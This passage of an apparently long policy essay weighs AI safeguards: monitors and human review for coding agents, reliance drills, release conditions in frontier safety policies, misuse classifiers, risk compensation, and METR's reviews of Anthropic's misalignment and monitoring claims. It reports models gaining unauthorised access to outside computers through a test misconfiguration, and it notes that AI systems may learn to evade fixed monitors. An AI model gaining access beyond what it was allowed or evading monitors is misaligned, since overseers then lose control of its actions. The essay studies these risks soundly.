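The case for requiring an automated monitor is stronger, since it seems to prevent far more harm. But Anthropic already provides one by default, so a requirement would mainly affect other companies and people who turn the checks off. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start without checks, which suggests that many people turn them off. Some of those sessions may run on isolated machines where little can go wrong, and a sensible law would exempt them.

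A law that only required "a monitor" would allow a very poor one. The law would need to include a test with a maximum miss rate and a limit on false alarms, and someone other than the developer should choose the test cases. These should include cases where it is unclear what the agent is permitted to do as well as obvious dangers, because the same monitor can do very well on one kind and poorly on the other. The test would also have to change regularly, since people and AI systems may find ways to get around any fixed monitor.

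I think the best rule would require the monitor to check every risky action and a person to also decide on the few that could do serious, permanent damage, such as deleting live data. Either could stop an action. Many developers already want something like this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code.

Limiting the number of review requests should also make human reviewers more effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired and finds that sending them more actions can make the outcome less safe. For example, suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions among thousands of harmless ones. A reviewer who sees every action might catch 10 of the dangerous ones. If the reviewer instead sees only the riskiest actions, including 80 of the dangerous ones, they might catch half of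 those 80, or 40.

Those numbers are invented, and real people may not become that much more careful. In Yan's experiment, having a model screen the actions first cut requests from 18 to 10, but people blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far, no better than the 59.6% they blocked when they saw every request. The session was short, though, so fatigue may not have had time to build up. The remaining requests should also be made easier to judge, for example by listing the files a command will delete and who owns them.

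### Practice drills

If a law relies on people to catch mistakes, it should require some evidence that they do. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes secretly adding a mistake to an AI system's output and seeing whether the user notices. In one of the paper's examples, a system that drafts doctors' emails to patients puts a medical error into one draft in a thousand, and stops the doctor from sending that draft. Many companies already run similar tests by sending staff fake scam emails.

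A drill has to be safe, so the organisation first chooses a suitable mistake and considers what could go wrong. Afterwards it checks that nobody was harmed, tells people what they missed and offers training to those who keep missing things. Coding agents are well suited to drills. Anthropic's experiment was almost one already, and it shows that a company can change the text of a request without putting any real system at risk.

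Nobody knows yet whether drills make people more careful. Hunter and colleagues suggest a trial in which about 150 medical students would work without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills. They also warn that drills could make staff anxious, lead them to reject good advice, or lead them to switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. A developer who keeps falling for fake requests might turn the requests off.

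Drills would be a useful measurement even if they didn't change behaviour. If a company ran 100 of them and its developers caught 14, the true catch rate would probably be between about 9% and 22%. A regulator could reasonably conclude that those developers weren't overseeing the agent effectively, whatever the company's written policy required.

A low score doesn't show why developers missed the commands, however. Hunter and colleagues define overreliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone, but some developers may not recognise a dangerous command even when they read it carefully. The company could find out by showing developers the same commands outside their normal work and asking which are dangerous. Those who can identify the dangerous commands but missed them in the drill need fewer requests or more practice, while the others need requests that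 explain what the command will do.

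## Safeguards as a condition for releasing more capable AI models

Users of seat belts or coding monitors might take more risks because they have these safeguards. With powerful AI models, the developer may be the one taking more risks, because a good safeguard can be its reason for releasing a model it would otherwise have held back. Such a release is usually allowed by the developer's own safety policy, whereas drivers who speed up because they are wearing a belt undermine the belt's purpose.

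### How release conditions work

Large AI companies have safety frameworks, which are written policies for dealing with the most serious dangers of new models. A typical framework names a danger, such as help with making biological weapons, and describes how capable a model would have to be to contribute to it. The company tests new models against that threshold and must add stronger safeguards before releasing any model that crosses it.

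OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, has two such thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #181* that OpenAI classified its Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity but still kept it on track for a wide release. The framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

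Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the policy had until then come into force mainly to address people misusing models, rather than models causing harm on their own initiative. The policy has since changed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that the third version drops the company's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed costly decisions the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model.

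The laws mostly require companies to write such frameworks and follow them. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and explain how they use its tests in deciding whether to release a model. The law leaves the thresholds and the quality of the safeguards to the company. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that sign it agree to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, but signing is voluntary and the companies largely define "acceptable" themselves.

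### A release protected by misuse classifiers

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards designed for models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was that capable, though it hadn't established that it was. The safeguards included classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests and answers.

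Anthropic had published error rates for an earlier version of these classifiers, tested on an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of 10,000 artificial attempts to get forbidden answers, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

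By the harm formula, people would have to make about 20 times as many attempts to cancel a reduction from 86% to 4.4%. That is an excellent result if the company would have released the same model anyway, but less reassuring if the company would otherwise have withheld it.

Suppose that 1,000 people ask for help with a weapon. The old model doesn't know enough to help any of them. The new one would help 860 without classifiers and 44 with them. Compared with an unprotected release, the classifiers prevent 816 dangerous answers. Compared with no release, the company has added 44. (Getting an answer is still a long way from making a weapon, and some of the 44 might have got the same answer from a competitor's model. The new model also has benefits.)

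These rates also hold only if the classifiers are working as the company believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review of the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice. Anthropic then revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons for the worse. Testing the classifiers' accuracy would not have revealed the gap.

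### The climb to Armageddon

The 44 extra answers come from a safeguard that works fairly well. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) accept that AI might destroy humanity and draw the more radical conclusion that safeguards could make the outcome worse.

They start with a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling eventually, so anyone who gives it to her turns a few broken bones into a fatal fall. The version about AI has four premises:

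1. A safety failure will happen. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to turn out.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safeguards than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

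It follows that we shouldn't provide the safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues don't apply this argument to safety measures in general. Sterilising a scalpel doesn't lead to a more dangerous scalpel, so the second and third premises are false in that case. The argument fits a release condition much better, because the purpose of the condition is to let the company move on to a more capable model.

Suppose developers plan four models, each more powerful than the last. A failure of the first would kill 10,000 people, the second 100,000, the third 1 million and the fourth 10 million. Safeguards reduce the chance of failure for each of the first three models from 50% to 10%. The fourth is certain to fail if built, with or without safeguards. Any failure ends development.

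The chance of reaching the fourth model is 12.5% without safeguards (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) and 72.9% with them. The first row of the table gives the expected deaths, and the other rows change one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Expected deaths without safeguards | Expected deaths with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The fourth model is certain to fail, and the first failure ends development | 1,405,000 | 7,381,000 |
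| The fourth model fails as often as the others, and the first failure ends development | 780,000 | 820,000 |
| The fourth model is certain to fail, and development continues after every failure | 10,555,000 | 10,111,000 |

In the first row, safeguards multiply expected deaths by about five. In the second row, the fourth model is no longer certain to fail, but safeguards still do slight harm because each failure is ten times as bad as the one before. If safeguards cut the fourth model's chance of failure to 5%, expected deaths would drop to about 456,000 and the safeguards would be well worth having. Whether safeguards are worth having therefore depends on how fast the danger grows compared with how fast the safeguards improve.

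### Replies to the argument

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this, partly because every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, which limits its reliability. Near-perfect safety also takes precision, while great power can do damage even when used at random. They compare the task to darts, where hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye may be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. Finally, even if AI helps us improve safeguards as quickly as it becomes more dangerous, the balance will fluctuate, and a brief lapse late in the process could be disastrous.

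These are good reasons to expect that something will eventually go wrong, but they don't make it certain. The difference between the first two rows shows how much the argument depends on certainty.

Mitigators challenge the second premise. They accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage, much as a climber can have a net as well as chalk. Cappelen and colleagues answer that damage is usually harder to undo than to prevent, and that mitigation may spread failures out in time. On the scale above, a failure certain to come with the third model would kill 1 million people. An even chance of failure with the second or fourth model would kill about 5 million on average, although the average timing is the same. But Cappelen and colleagues concede that some measures, such as handles fixed to the rock, both help prevent a fall and soften it, and that these could be a good idea. A monitor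 that can shut down an AI system might be one such measure.

Holists object to looking only at the first failure. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much worse, because that attack now hits the town, but it still saves lives. The third row of the table works the same way. Cappelen and colleagues respond that AI catastrophe, unlike the later attacks, isn't certain. A small early disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one, and AI that seems safe may attract more money and make the larger one happen sooner.

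This response relies on people learning the right lesson from a small disaster. They sometimes do, as when children's deaths led regulators to allow gentler airbags. But people can also learn from failures that a safeguard stops. A monitor that records each dangerous action it blocks gives the developer much of the same information without 10,000 deaths.

Even someone who accepts every premise doesn't have to remove the safeguards. If a climber is certain to fall, the obvious advice is to come down. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument, and either would make more sense than releasing a dangerous model without safeguards.

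### When developers spend safety on capability

The third premise is really a prediction about developers. In 2022 Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three co-authors proposed an economic model of when it would hold. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* summarises it. ("SPT" stands for safety-performance trade-off.)

In the model, companies compete to build the most capable AI, and for any given technology, more performance means less safety. A breakthrough in safety research makes every level of performance safer, so the risk would fall if companies kept building the same systems. But each company can now accept the added risk of a more powerful system, and a company that holds back may lose to a rival that builds one. Competition can therefore cancel the entire safety benefit of the breakthrough.

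Companies can use a safety gain to build more capable AI only if they have room to increase performance. In the model, they have no room at the performance boundary, where going further is prohibitively expensive whatever the risk, so a safety gain there always reduces risk. Oddly, this implies that safety research may do the most good when companies are reckless, because reckless companies are already at the boundary. Somewhat careful companies are holding back performance, and a small safety improvement gives them a reason to stop holding back.

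In the model, a breakthrough can also increase total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation thinks are highly unlikely to hold in practice. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research helps push out the boundary.

Competition isn't essential to the result. *Notes on risk compensation* describes a single developer that chooses a level of capability, C, after other people have done an amount of safety work, S. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The developer values survival at C + k, where k is how much better life without AI is than catastrophe, which counts as zero. It therefore picks the C that maximises

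e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The answer is C = S − k, or zero if k is larger than S. The table uses k = 1 to show what happens as safety work increases, first with no limit on capability and then with a limit of 3.

| Safety work | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of survival | Capability chosen, maximum of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
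| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 100 | 99 | 37% | 3 | 97% |

*Notes on risk compensation* describes a case in which AI is so dangerous that the developer releases nothing and everyone survives. A little safety work then makes release worthwhile, which lowers the chance of survival. If capability has no limit, more safety work keeps lowering that chance. If there is a limit, the developer eventually gains nothing from taking more risk, and further safety work greatly improves the chance of survival. The paper gives aircraft as an example. If planes crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer.

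Developers use safety gains to increase capability when fear of an accident is holding them back. This condition is similar in both models and matters more than the percentages, which mean nothing by themselves. Few developers would knowingly accept a 39% chance of catastrophe.

A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* argued that AI companies were not yet showing "meaningful restraint", so there was nothing to compensate for and safety work was simply good. The post's author largely agreed about the present but expected restraint to become more important as AI became more dangerous. The Mythos delay suggests that restraint has started to matter, at least at one company. If Anthropic holds back a model until its safeguards are ready, better safeguards bring the release forward.

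A policy leaves the most room for risk compensation when it sets an acceptable level of risk and lets the company release any model below it. Each improvement in safeguards then allows the company to release a more capable model, until the estimated risk is back at the limit. Wilde claimed that drivers have a target level of risk, which nobody could measure, whereas this kind of policy would state the target explicitly. That may be reasonable if the limit is low and the company can tell when it has reached it.

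### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, tries to show that its models are within such a limit. In the part on misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, Anthropic argues that its models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent most of the harm from the remaining misalignment. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its controls would prevent a catastrophe if unknown misalignment affected everything a model does.

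Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess in October was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

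The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

If the risk is low because models have limited capability, it may rise with the next model, even if every safeguard stays in place. Cappelen and colleagues compare this kind of safety to that of a climber who is only four feet up. A year without a catastrophe would also be weak evidence that the safeguards work, because the models might not have been able to cause one.

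METR came to a similar view about another danger, that AI could speed up AI research faster than anyone can manage. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and a release condition is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has met it.

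Outsiders can't easily settle the matter either. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the information could help other developers advance faster, is fair, but the public must still take METR's word for much of its conclusion.

### Why averages don't work for catastrophes

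A company can learn the rate of a frequent, minor harm from experience. If a classifier refuses 0.38% of harmless conversations, a sample of 100,000 of them will contain about 380 refusals, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10% of its true value. The company can change the classifier's threshold and see the effect within days. Regulators could do the same with dented cars or blocked health pages.

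Catastrophes are too rare for a record of safe releases to show that the risk is acceptably low. Even if companies released 500 powerful models without a catastrophe, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk was below about 0.6% per release. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, a 0.6% risk means 6,000 expected deaths per release. The calculation also assumes that every release carries the same risk, although each model may be more capable than the one before.

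Unlike the road hazards that stability control guards against, people who want to misuse a model look for what its classifiers miss. The 4.4% miss rate applies to a fixed set of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. But real attempts aren't independent. Most may fail however often people repeat them, while one that works may keep working for everyone who hears about it until the company notices. Last month's average miss rate could therefore be much higher or lower than next month's.

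Averages also mislead when many systems share a flaw. Suppose 1,000 companies each use a monitor with a 1% chance of failing in any year. If the monitors fail independently, about ten companies have a failure each year, and the others can learn from them. If all the monitors run on the same AI model and fail together, the average is still ten a year, but there are no failures in about 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 monitors fail at once in the remaining year.

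Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious, a rate of less than one in 100 million. But all four happened in cybersecurity tests built by a single outside partner. Although the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet.

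An earlier search covered only about 141,000 transcripts, from cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought the models might have had internet access. It found three of the incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts, about 2,500 times the rate in the larger search. Neither rate is much help in predicting how a model would behave after the next configuration mistake. The earlier search missed the fourth incident because Anthropic hadn't realised that another set of tests was connected to the internet.
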